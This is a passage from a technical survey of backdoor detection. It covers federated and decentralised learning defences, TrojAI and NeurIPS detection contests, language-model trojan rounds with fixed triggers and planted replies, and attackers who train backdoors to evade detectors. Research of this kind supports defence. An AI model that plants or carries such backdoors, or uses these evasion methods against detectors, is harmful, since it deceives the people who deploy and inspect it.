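Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022), in *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*, construct inputs on which the clients disagree. Differential testing comes from software engineering, where testers run several programs written for the same job and look for inputs that give different results. Here the server starts with about 20 ordinary pictures and repeats three steps 20 times:

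1. Run every client's model on the pictures and average its label probabilities.
2. Split the clients into two groups with similar averages.
3. Change the pixels slightly to move the centres of the two groups further apart.

The method treats the smaller group as suspicious if the final gap is large compared with the spread inside the larger group. The main tests used 50 clients, ten per round, of which one to three were compromised. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as aeroplanes. The method caught every compromised client and wrongly excluded fewer than 7% of honest ones. Once the model's accuracy had reached 85%, the backdoor never worked more than 15.5% of the time. Under Multi-Krum, a standard defence that averages only the updates closest to their neighbours, the backdoor's success rate reached 98.8% when three clients were compromised.

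These results depended heavily on the outlier test. The method rejected 23% of honest clients with the usual median-deviation test, and it missed every attacker with a version that treats values above and below the median separately. Kim, Chen and Koushanfar therefore combined features of both in their own test. They also say that the weights could stay encrypted because the server needs only the models' outputs. But step 3 uses gradients through every client's model, and a server that couldn't read the weights would have to estimate those gradients with many extra queries.

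### Letting the clients do the testing

Under secure aggregation, the server has no individual models to probe. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the clients test the combined model instead, since they have plenty of real data. In each round, the server sends the new model and about 20 recently accepted ones to ten randomly chosen clients. Each client runs them on its own data. For each model and label, it records how often the model misses examples of that label and how often it wrongly gives that label to other examples.

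The model's error rates normally change little from one round to the next. A new backdoor that makes the model label cars with striped backgrounds as birds may also make it mistake other things for birds. In BaFFLe, a client votes against the new model if the model's error rates have changed unusually, and the server discards the model if enough clients do so, for example five out of ten. BaFFLe's probes are ordinary pictures, so it detects a backdoor only if planting it also changes the model's errors on such pictures.

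With five votes needed for rejection, the clients caught every backdoored update in the main photo test and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean ones. But each setting included at most 15 backdoored updates, so the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. A server testing alone with its own small dataset wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean updates. On handwritten characters, BaFFLe missed every attack when clients compared the new model with about ten earlier ones, but caught them all when they used about 20.

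An attacker can train his update to behave normally on his own clean data, but he doesn't know what data the other clients have. When both the clients and the server voted, BaFFLe caught all the updates that Andreina and colleagues designed this way. Some voters may also be compromised, and the researchers estimate that the method tolerates about three compromised voters out of ten. BaFFLe can't identify the attacker, so the server has to discard every client's update from that round.

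*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) lets clients inspect each other's individual models. To preserve privacy, the models run inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that the computer's owner cannot read. Several of the researchers had worked on DeepSight, but they now objected that random inputs do not give meaningful predictions. Each client instead runs all the models on its own data and compares the outputs of every layer with those of the global model, which goes beyond probing because it uses the hidden layers. The client repeatedly removes the smaller group of unusual models until statistical tests no longer find a significant difference. The server then combines the clients' votes in a way that filters out dishonest ones.

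In the standard test, nine of 20 clients were compromised, and CrowdGuard classified every model correctly. It did so again with various triggers and mixtures of data, and with ten clients that each had pictures of a different class. The one exception was the first round of training from random weights, when it accepted every model, but backdoors planted that early had no effect. Checking 20 models in an enclave took a client about 30 seconds.

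The CrowdGuard paper also tested BaFFLe against an attacker who kept the malicious model close to the global one, and the backdoor worked 80% of the time. But the conditions were hard for BaFFLe, because it ran from round 100, after a 30-round warm-up. Andreina and colleagues recommend starting once the model has stabilised, and waited until at least round 500 in their own tests. The result shows that BaFFLe can fail early in training, but not how the two methods compare later.

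### Planting a test task

In the *BackdoorIndicator* method, the server first trains the global model on an indicator task, giving chosen labels to pictures unrelated to the model's real job, and then sends it to the clients. Honest training by the clients should erase the indicator task, but Li and Dai found that planting a second backdoor helps an earlier one with the same target label to survive. If a client returns a model that still performs the indicator task for some label, the server flags the update as a suspected backdoor for that label and excludes it.

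The researchers studied this effect in a photo classifier by planting one backdoor triggered by striped walls behind cars, then a second triggered by a pattern of pixels. Initially, the second backdoor hardly seemed to help the first survive. This was because the new training data had shifted the running averages that some layers keep of the values passing through them, as part of a common technique called batch normalisation. After the researchers corrected these averages, the first backdoor survived much better.

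The server does not need the trigger, the target label, or data like the clients' own. ICLScan and BackFlush test how easily a suspect model learns a second backdoor, whereas BackdoorIndicator tests whether the model keeps an earlier one.

*Coward* (2025) points out that the indicator pictures can cause false alarms. Neural networks often give unfamiliar pictures an arbitrary label with high confidence, so an honest client's model may give many indicator pictures the expected label by accident, and the server would flag it. *Coward* reverses the test by planting a task that conflicts with the attacker's backdoor and treating clients as suspicious if their models no longer perform that task.

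### When a client tests the server

In split learning, each client keeps its data and the first layers of the network, while a server holds the remaining layers. The client sends the outputs of its layers to the server, which returns gradients to train the client's layers. A dishonest server can return gradients that train those layers for another purpose, such as producing outputs from which the server can easily reconstruct the client's private images.

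SplitGuard, which Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek introduced in 2021, lets the client check for this. The client occasionally sends a batch with deliberately wrong labels and compares the gradients the server returns with those for ordinary batches. If the server is honestly training the model to predict the labels, the wrong labels should produce gradients that point in a clearly different direction and usually differ in size. A server pursuing another goal ignores the labels, so its gradients for the two kinds of batch look alike.

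The client has to use batches with false labels sparingly, because they also train an honest server's layers on wrong answers. A dishonest server could also learn to recognise batches whose labels make no sense and respond to those honestly. SplitGuard resembles backdoor probing because the client knows in advance how an honest server should respond to the false labels. However, it doesn't test for a backdoor in the sense used here, since the server's interference needs no trigger.

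### One-feature probes in a simulated drone fleet

A server can use detailed knowledge of its field to construct more specific probes. Drones usually navigate by GPS, and an attacker can broadcast counterfeit signals that make a receiver report the wrong position. In *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (October 2026), Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues studied drones that jointly train a small network to label signals as authentic or spoofed, using ten measurements of signal quality.

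Two of the ten clients were compromised. In 40% of their spoofed examples, they replaced the signal's strength relative to noise with a value typical of authentic signals and changed the label to "authentic". They tripled the size of their updates. They also reported an accuracy of 99%, because the server gave more weight to clients that reported higher accuracy.

To build its probes, the server takes spoofed examples from its own trusted data and replaces one measurement with a typical authentic value. It does this separately for each of the eight measurements that help to distinguish authentic from spoofed signals. Let $d_{i,f}$ be client $i$'s recall on the probes for measurement $f$, meaning the share that its model still recognises as spoofed. The client's suspicion score is

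$$s_i=\max_f\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{m_f-d_{i,f}}{\mathrm{MAD}_f+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $m_f$ is the median recall of all clients, $\mathrm{MAD}_f$ is the median distance from that median, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the median recall on one set of probes is 0.40, the median distance is 0.02, and a compromised client's model has a recall of 0.10. Its score is then about $0.30/0.02=15$. Above a score of 2, the client's influence falls exponentially, so this client would have almost none.

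Finally, the server takes the median of the weighted updates for each model parameter instead of the average, which limits the effect of any extreme update that the probes miss. The table shows the results when all clients have similar data. Backdoor lift is the share of triggered spoofed signals that the model accepts as authentic, minus the share that an honestly trained model accepts.

| How the server combines updates | Backdoor lift | Server time per round |
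|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by reported accuracy | +0.3036 | 1.3 ms |
| Plain average | +0.2415 | 1.0 ms |
| Median alone | +0.0646 | 0.9 ms |
| Multi-Krum, set for two attackers | +0.0061 | 1.4 ms |
| Probes alone | +0.0039 | 38.0 ms |
| Probes and median | −0.0265 | 38.6 ms |

The small negative lift means that slightly fewer triggered signals got through than in the honest run, so the full method removed the whole measured effect of the attack. Counting each client once per round over three runs, the method flagged compromised clients in all 72 cases and honest clients in one of 288.

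The detector was weak even without an attack. It recognised only 53% of spoofed signals and accepted 64% of those with the trigger value. The backdoor raised that acceptance rate to 94% under the accuracy-weighted average. An attacker who could set the one measurement used as the trigger would get past a detector without the backdoor more often than not, which limits the defence's practical benefit.

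Multi-Krum did almost as well as the probes alone and took far less time, but the operator must specify the expected number of attackers. With this set to two, its lift rose to +0.1609 with three compromised clients and +0.2837 with four, while the full method's lift never exceeded +0.0114. A cautious operator could have set Multi-Krum for three attackers, but its guarantee requires at least $2f+3$ clients for $f$ attackers, so it would not have held for four with only ten clients.

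The attacker and the server both used the 75th percentile of authentic values, so one set of probes contained the exact trigger. A real server might not have this advantage. The defence also worked when the researchers moved the trigger to other measurements or used two at once, but all of these were among the eight the server probed. A backdoor that responded only to some other value might have gone undetected.

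The match between the probes and the trigger also makes the test against an adaptive attacker less convincing. Jedrzejczak and colleagues trained the compromised models to respond to the probes as honest models do. This made the clients look much less suspicious, but it also destroyed the backdoor, because it trained the models to reject the same inputs that the attacker wanted them to accept. An attacker whose trigger was not covered by the probes would not face this conflict.

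The clients were also simulated. All the data came from a single receiver, and the researchers divided them among ten imaginary drones. Real drones have different receivers and fly in different places, so their data would differ more. To test part of this, the researchers varied the share of spoofed signals between clients:

| Spoofed share of a client's data | Compromised clients flagged | Lift, probes alone | Lift, median alone | Lift, both |
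|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 40% for every client | 100% | +0.0039 | +0.0646 | −0.0265 |
| 19% to 59% | 8% | +0.2374 | +0.0710 | +0.0647 |
| 12% to 72% | 0% | +0.2482 | +0.1046 | +0.1002 |

When clients' data differed, the probes became nearly useless, and almost all the remaining protection came from the median. Larger differences between honest clients increase $\mathrm{MAD}_f$, which lowers the suspicion scores. If $\mathrm{MAD}_f$ rose from 0.02 to 0.16 in the example above, the compromised client's score would fall from 15 to about 1.9, just below the threshold, although its model had not changed. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 didn't solve the problem, because in the milder case the server then flagged only 39% of compromised clients and also flagged 12% of honest ones.

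### Measuring how quickly a model forgets

In November 2026, Kim, Cai and colleagues introduced SURA in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*. The server copies each client's model and trains the copy to do worse on ten clean pictures by moving its weights in the direction that increases its errors. It repeats this 12 times with the same pictures and measures how much the loss has risen. Backdoored models tend to get worse faster than models without a backdoor. Kim and colleagues support this with experiments but do not prove that it must happen.

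Batch normalisation causes trouble here, as it did for BackdoorIndicator. The repeated training changes the running averages as well as the weights, and both affect the loss. SURA keeps the damaged weights $\theta_{i,12}$ but restores the averages $b$ that the global model had before the test. The response of client $i$ is

$$v_i=L(\theta_{i,12},\,b)-L(\theta_{i,0},\,b)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the ten pictures and $\theta_{i,0}$ are the weights before the damage. The server then applies the median-deviation test and rejects clients whose loss has risen unusually far. At equal false positive rates, restoring the averages cut the attack success rate from 29% to 0.83%.

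The main experiment trained a classifier to sort small photographs into 100 classes. It had 20 clients whose data differed greatly ($\alpha=0.1$), and four of them were compromised. The table gives the average success rate of six attacks. MASA is an earlier method based on the same kind of unlearning, and AlignIns compares the directions of the clients' updates.

| Defence | Clean pictures on the server | Attack success rate |
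|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32% |
| Multi-Krum | 0 | 81.64% |
| AlignIns | 0 | 11.50% |
| MASA | 10 | 80.14% |
| MASA | 500 | 0.35% |
| SURA | 10 | 0.53% |

SURA rejected 95.2% of compromised clients and 1.65% of honest ones, and made each round about 16% longer. With three other random sets of ten pictures, the average attack success rate stayed below 1%.

SURA and the drone defence both divide by the spread between clients, yet SURA worked even when clients' data differed greatly. One reason may be that SURA tests every client's model on the same general task of forgetting ten pictures, while the drone probes measure recall, which depends directly on how many spoofed examples a client's model was trained on. SURA's threshold also came from earlier honest runs, so it already allowed for normal differences between clients.

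That calibration worked poorly when Kim and colleagues applied it to a different network and a ten-class dataset, where the average attack success rate was 26.13%. This was lower than the 48.65% for MASA with 500 pictures, but still far too high for a defence that anyone would rely on. A server operator would probably have to recalibrate SURA for each new model, which requires training runs known to be free of attackers.

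The ten pictures must also stay secret. Attackers who knew the method but not the pictures succeeded less than 1% of the time. Attackers who had the exact pictures and could adjust both the direction and the size of their updates succeeded 94.91% of the time. The server could change the pictures regularly, but it would need a supply of clean ones.

### Neighbours checking one another

Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant, or node, exchanges models directly with a few neighbours and averages what it receives. Nobody sees all the updates, so a node has few models to compare. In *Your Neighbors Know* (May 2026), Biswas, Boutet and colleagues introduced ARGUS, in which neighbours share their probe results.

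When a node receives a model, it runs a trigger inversion for every label, using at most one of its own images per class. If a recovered trigger works often enough, the node queries the sender's other neighbours for triggers they have found. It rejects the model only if enough of them return a similar one.

The comparison is meant to remove false alarms caused by differences between the nodes' data. An honest node with mostly cat pictures will send out a model that leans towards "cat", and a neighbour can easily find a pattern that pushes it further. But this pattern depends on the neighbour's own pictures, so another neighbour tends to find a different one. When the model has a backdoor, both neighbours find a pattern in roughly the same place, such as the bottom-right corner. ARGUS therefore compares the general layout of the triggers rather than their exact pixels. It sets the similarity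 threshold using simulated random patterns, so it doesn't need an example of a real trigger.

Biswas and colleagues tested networks of 16 nodes, each with three neighbours. Two nodes were attackers that vouched for each other and tried to get honest nodes rejected. The table gives percentages, and the last column shows the accuracy of an ideal defence given the identities of the attackers. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer.

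| Dataset | Attack success: no defence | Multi-Krum | ARGUS | Clean accuracy: Multi-Krum | ARGUS | Ideal defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, very unlike data ($\alpha=0.25$) | 78.0 | 17.8 | 6.9 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10, less unlike data ($\alpha=0.5$) | 72.4 | 15.1 | 1.7 | 47.4 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| FEMNIST | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 73.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 46.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 43.3 | 48.2 |

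Multi-Krum stopped the attack as well as ARGUS on the last two datasets and was slightly more accurate on FEMNIST. The attackers ignored their neighbours' updates to preserve the backdoor, so their models drifted from the others. Multi-Krum is designed to catch such outliers. ARGUS did better on CIFAR-10, where honest models also differed a lot from one another.

A separate test on CIFAR-10, with data that differed greatly between nodes, shows how much the neighbours' answers matter. Nodes that relied only on their own trigger searches rejected 82% of all updates, which stopped the backdoor but left accuracy 13 percentage points lower than with the ideal defence. Nodes that also consulted their neighbours rejected 14%, about the same as the ideal defence.

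ARGUS still accepted about one in five backdoored updates on CIFAR-10. It makes up for these misses by keeping a record of each neighbour and permanently excluding any it repeatedly rejects. Biswas and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have less than a 1% chance of remaining after 50 rounds, even allowing for dependence between misses in successive rounds.

ARGUS needs enough honest nodes to check a suspicion. In the tested networks, a node that suspects a neighbour can ask only two others, and one of them may be an attacker. Multi-agent language systems in which agents check each other have a similar weakness. ARGUS also assumes that all attackers use the same small patch. It would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a meaningful feature, such as racing stripes on a car, because it searches for a pattern in a fixed place. Natural triggers could also lead it to flag an honest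 model, since several neighbours might independently find the same aeroplane-like pattern in that model. The false triggers in these experiments mostly looked random, but larger models trained on more varied pictures might behave differently.

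## Independent tests: blind contests, public models and missed triggers

Most of the results so far come from people testing their own methods. They chose the models and the attacks, and some picked the threshold after seeing the scores. An outside test runs the detector on unfamiliar models and triggers with settings fixed in advance, and detectors often do worse under these conditions.

### The TrojAI programme

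IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020, and NIST ran most of its tests. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 27 datasets with 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later ones added text models, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in 2024, language models.

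In each round, the organisers published some labelled models so that teams could build and tune a detector. Each team then sent its detector to NIST as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on hidden models with the network disconnected, so nobody on the team could look at a suspicious model and adjust the verdict. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they could have slowly tuned a detector to the hidden test set. NIST kept a third, holdout set to check for this. In the round it studied, detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, but no better on the test set than on the holdout set.

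The organisers also made the backdoors harder to find. Many were source-specific, and the training data included pictures from other classes that had the trigger but were correctly labelled, like the decoys in Yang and colleagues' attack. Some triggers worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour, and a model could have up to four triggers.

NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a probability $q$ that a model is backdoored, the penalty is $-\ln q$ when the model is backdoored and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it is clean. Answering 50% every time gives a penalty of 0.69 per model, while calling a clean model 99.9% likely to be backdoored gives a penalty of 6.9. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, and the programme later made AUC its main measure.

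AUC does not depend on a decision threshold, but a real user has to choose one. In one 2020 image round, a trigger-inversion entry had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times that of always answering 50%. It ranked models fairly well, but a user who trusted its probabilities would have made confident mistakes.

The best trigger-inversion entries had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four image rounds and 0.92 to 0.95 in the text rounds up to January 2022. The choice of method mattered a lot. In the February 2021 image round, one team's inversion method scored 0.93 and another's scored 0.61. Reese and colleagues list an inversion result of only 0.71 for models that detect malicious network traffic.

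### Probes compared with detectors that read the weights

Some TrojAI teams never ran the suspect model. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones by their weights. They used only the 1,000 weights that best separated the two groups in the labelled models. Many TrojAI models were fine-tuned versions of one public model, so they first subtracted that model's weights, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning.

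The table compares AUCs on the hidden test models. The third column shows the best rival on the leaderboard, regardless of method, and the last column shows the best result that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion.

| Round and task | Weights only | Best rival | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, street signs | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
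| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 14, agent avoiding lava | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 | none listed |
| 16, lava game, randomised | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two perfect scores in the last column provide little evidence about trigger inversion, because the method that Reese and colleagues describe for these games measures how an agent's decisions respond to small changes in ordinary scenes and does not search for a trigger. In round 16, the weight classifier had an AUC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69, which is no better than answering 50% every time.

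The weight classifier depends on the hidden models resembling the published ones. In round 13, where the hidden models had different triggers and came from a different mix of data, it did no better than chance. ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion method from a Purdue University team, scored 0.93. Its designers point out that round 10 favoured classifiers trained on other models because it used only two architectures and one dataset.

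Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needed about 50 labelled models of the same architecture. A contest can supply these, but someone checking a single downloaded model would have to train them. In many rounds, every model was also fine-tuned from one source, which Reese and colleagues acknowledge made detection significantly easier for methods that compare weights.

Regularities in the contest also helped the probes. In round 10, a backdoor detector had ten minutes per model, while adapted versions of scanners such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours. ODSCAN finished within a few minutes, partly because it considered only polygon-shaped patches. Its designers argue that patches are the realistic threat to models that detect physical objects, but this restriction also matched the contest, where the organisers used polygon triggers. ODSCAN would probably do worse against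 a trigger that changes the whole scene.

The organisers had also trained their models to resist adversarial examples as far as practical, so that natural triggers would cause fewer false alarms. Suppliers of ordinary models seldom do this. In round 2, where the models lacked this training, natural triggers caused many false alarms, and one team wrote a separate filter to remove them.

Detectors built for one round often failed on another. When NIST ran entries from three image rounds on each other's models, one team's detectors did well in round 3 but poorly in rounds 2 and 4. Another team's later detectors worked across more rounds. According to Reese and colleagues, many detectors worked on new architectures but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the kind of trigger. This is consistent with the 2025 finding that unusually hard or gentle training defeats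 detectors.

A weight classifier also gives a user less to act on, since it returns only a probability, while a successful trigger search returns a pattern she can try on the model. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models by their weights, then using trigger inversion to confirm any suspicions.

### The language-model rounds

In the language-model round of April 2024, detectors from four teams scored a perfect AUC of 1.00. One was BAIT, which searches for the planted output. BAIT scored 1.00 again after the organisers revised the round, and its designers say they had not adjusted it.

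The hidden test set contained only six clean and six backdoored models. A detector that guessed would rank all 12 correctly about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a detector that raised no false alarms on six clean models could still have an underlying false positive rate as high as 39%.

The backdoors in this round were unusually easy to find because each trigger and each planted reply was a fixed string of words, which training had made the models very likely to complete. Given "mercury", for example, one model would continue with the rest of its trigger, "laboratory thermometer". This helps any probe that looks for overconfident continuations.

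Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) built such a probe for this round in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*. The probe compares the suspect with a clean model to choose promising first tokens, lets the suspect continue from each one, and looks for long runs of tokens with probabilities close to 1. It then alters each candidate slightly, for example by changing capital letters, and checks whether the reply stays the same. Bhasin and colleagues say the search would need significant changes to handle backdoors without a fixed reply.

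The organisers later made backdoors of that kind. In a round from October 2024, a triggered model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised a made-up product, often one related to the question. The final report's list of trigger-inversion results doesn't include this round.

The organisers had also required every trigger in the April round's backdoored models to work more than 95% of the time. For the final report, researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute retested the four perfect detectors on 12 language models with less reliable triggers. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. A less reliable trigger may still be good enough for an attacker who can use it repeatedly.

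Detectors did much better in a similar retest of the question-answering round. Most of the weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 for attack success, compared with the contest's minimum of 0.75. The median fall in AUC across all submitted detectors was less than 0.05. Weak triggers are therefore not always harder to detect, and it isn't clear why the results differed so much. The language-model test was small, and its detectors relied more directly on how firmly a model had memorised its trigger or planted reply.

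### The Trojan Detection Challenges

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used image classifiers with backdoors that the organisers had designed to evade detection. For each of four tasks, contestants received 250 labelled models, half of them backdoored. Unlike most TrojAI models, these models were trained from random weights.

The neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network does, so two networks trained from scratch may store the same feature in different positions. This makes it harder for a detector that reads weights to compare them. Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each block by size, which discards their positions but makes different networks comparable.

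| Task | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Huster and colleagues obtained these scores by repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the labelled models for testing, because the labels of the hidden models were not public. The scores are therefore not official contest results. Sorting can also make detection worse when models share a starting point. On one architecture in TrojAI's round 11, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. A tester therefore needs to know how the suspect model began its training, which a supplier may not reveal.

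The 2023 challenge included language models whose triggers produced particular replies. Bhasin and colleagues write that this contest and a related one showed that prompt-search methods such as GCG recover planted triggers poorly. The related contest used five Llama-2 models that its organisers had backdoored through human feedback, with triggers such as "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Contestants found other strings that made the models give harmful replies. Hughes and colleagues later had the same problem when their searches found jailbreaks instead of the attacker's phrase.

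### Public models presumed to be clean

Contest organisers train their own clean models, which may differ from those that people download. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SECURITYNET*, collected 910 image classifiers from public sources. Excluding models made for security research, they ran three backdoor detectors on models trained on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

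| Detector | CIFAR-10 models flagged | SVHN models flagged | Time for one small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 20.9% | 13.7% | 802 seconds |
| STRIP | 0% | 0% | 32 seconds |
| NEO | 0% | 0% | 18 seconds |

Neural Cleanse, which looks for a label with an unusually small trigger, ran at its default threshold. In its designers' 2019 tests, it had flagged none of the clean models. The new rates are closer to those Yang and colleagues found in their tests, where it wrongly flagged 28% of clean CIFAR-10 models.

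NEO covers small regions of a picture with the picture's main colour. If this changes the model's answer, NEO pastes the region's original content onto other pictures and raises an alarm if most of their labels change too.

Zhang and colleagues tested STRIP and NEO only on clean pictures, which contain no trigger for a backdoored model to respond to. The zeros for these methods therefore don't measure how many backdoors they would catch. STRIP's usual threshold is set for 1% false positives, so it should flag about 20 of the 2,000 pictures. It flagged none, which suggests a more lenient setting that would also miss more triggers.

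The false positive rates for Neural Cleanse depend on the assumption that the models were clean. Zhang and colleagues had good reasons to assume this. Many of the models came from established libraries, and they had excluded models published with backdoor research. They also examined the recovered triggers. One that covered much of the picture and showed the digit 8 looks like a natural trigger, as does another with the outline of a bird, the class being tested.

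Nobody had a verified history of each model's training. Inspecting a recovered trigger can't establish whether a model has a backdoor, because Neural Cleanse sometimes recovers a pattern that looks nothing like the planted trigger, as it did for the Trojan Attack models. If a few of the flagged models did have backdoors, those alarms were correct and the actual false positive rate is slightly lower. Some of the unflagged models could also have backdoors that Neural Cleanse cannot find.

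### How often an alarm is right

In the first section's example, one model in 100 had a backdoor, and about five alarms in six were false. Suppose instead that only one in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that the detector again catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it flags 95 of the 100 backdoored ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

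$$\frac{95}{95+4995}\approx 1.9\%$$

About 98 alarms in 100 are therefore false. The numbers in this example are invented, and no one knows the real share of backdoored models in public repositories. With the 20.9% false-positive rate that Zhang and colleagues measured for Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, and the same 95% detection rate, about one alarm in 220 would be correct.

About half the models in TrojAI had backdoors, so 95% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct. AUC doesn't depend on the share of backdoored models, so a user can't tell from a high contest score how many alarms would be false.

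If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. To show that a detector is this good, a tester would have to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's largest hidden test set had 504 models, about half of them clean.

A second detector can help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 27% of the models that both flagged would have backdoors. But a natural trigger that causes a false positive in one trigger search will often cause one in another, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. A weight classifier and a trigger search may share fewer mistakes than two trigger searches would.

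### Missed triggers

Retests by rival researchers are independent of a method's designers but not neutral, because the researchers usually want to show that their own defence is better. Li and colleagues, whose test of STRIP on ResNet-18 was mentioned earlier, also tested the input filter that comes with Neural Cleanse. Once Neural Cleanse has recovered a trigger, the filter flags any picture that strongly activates the neurons associated with that trigger. Li and colleagues tried various thresholds and reported each rival method's best result at about 5% false positives. The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures that each method missed.

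| Trigger | Classes it was trained on | Neural Cleanse filter | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard pattern | one | 1.5% | 91.8% |
| Faint chessboard pattern | nine | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Single bright pixel | one | 19.1% | 86.7% |
| Single bright pixel | nine | 9.6% | 84.5% |
| Small white square | one | 100% | 99.1% |
| Small white square | nine | 13.6% | 99.9% |

The last result for STRIP is surprising because STRIP was designed to detect triggers like this one, a white square that works on every class. It did much better on patches in tests by Guo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. Results for the same method and dataset can evidently depend heavily on the network, the training and how the testers blend the pictures.

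All these triggers were fixed patterns. In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022) studied an attack that makes a different trigger for each picture. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 99.4% of the time. When a picture carried a trigger made for another picture, the model still gave the right label 88.7% of the time. The attack therefore has no single patch that works on every picture, which is the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse searches for. Do and colleagues found that neither Neural Cleanse nor three searches of their own, which allowed a different trigger for each picture, could recover the triggers.

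Backdoors that use warping are similarly hard to detect because warping moves pixels instead of replacing them. In tests by Yang et al., Neural Cleanse failed to identify 74% of CIFAR-10 backdoors that used warping. Guo et al. and Liu et al. found that STRIP was no better than guessing on warping or on an invisible pattern that varied with the picture. At a false positive rate of 5%, guessing would miss 95% of triggers.

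Newer defences do better because they assume less about the trigger. Do and colleagues train a network to redraw each picture while keeping what the classifier needs to recognise it. They run the classifier on both versions and flag the picture if the labels differ. This works if the redrawing removes the trigger, whatever its shape. They report that the method clearly outperformed the older defences on five attacks. In their main experiments, they trained the network on 70% of each dataset's test pictures, or 7,000 labelled pictures for CIFAR-10, which is far more than STRIP needs.

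The newer methods need outside tests as much as the old ones did. FeatureRE did well on warping and varying triggers in its designers' tests, but it detected only 44% of backdoored models when HTell's designers retested it in 2026.

### Attackers who expect the test

An attacker who knows which probe a customer will use can prepare for it. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which a TrojAI team built backdoors to resist gradient-based trigger searches. The searches failed to detect the backdoors, which still worked and evaded other kinds of defence as well as before. Most published detectors come with code, so a customer should assume that a capable attacker has tried them.

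Defenders can respond by keeping part of the test secret, as Xu and colleagues did with their random classifier weights, or by using several unrelated tests. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. Combining detectors improved results on the test models, but not always on the holdout models.
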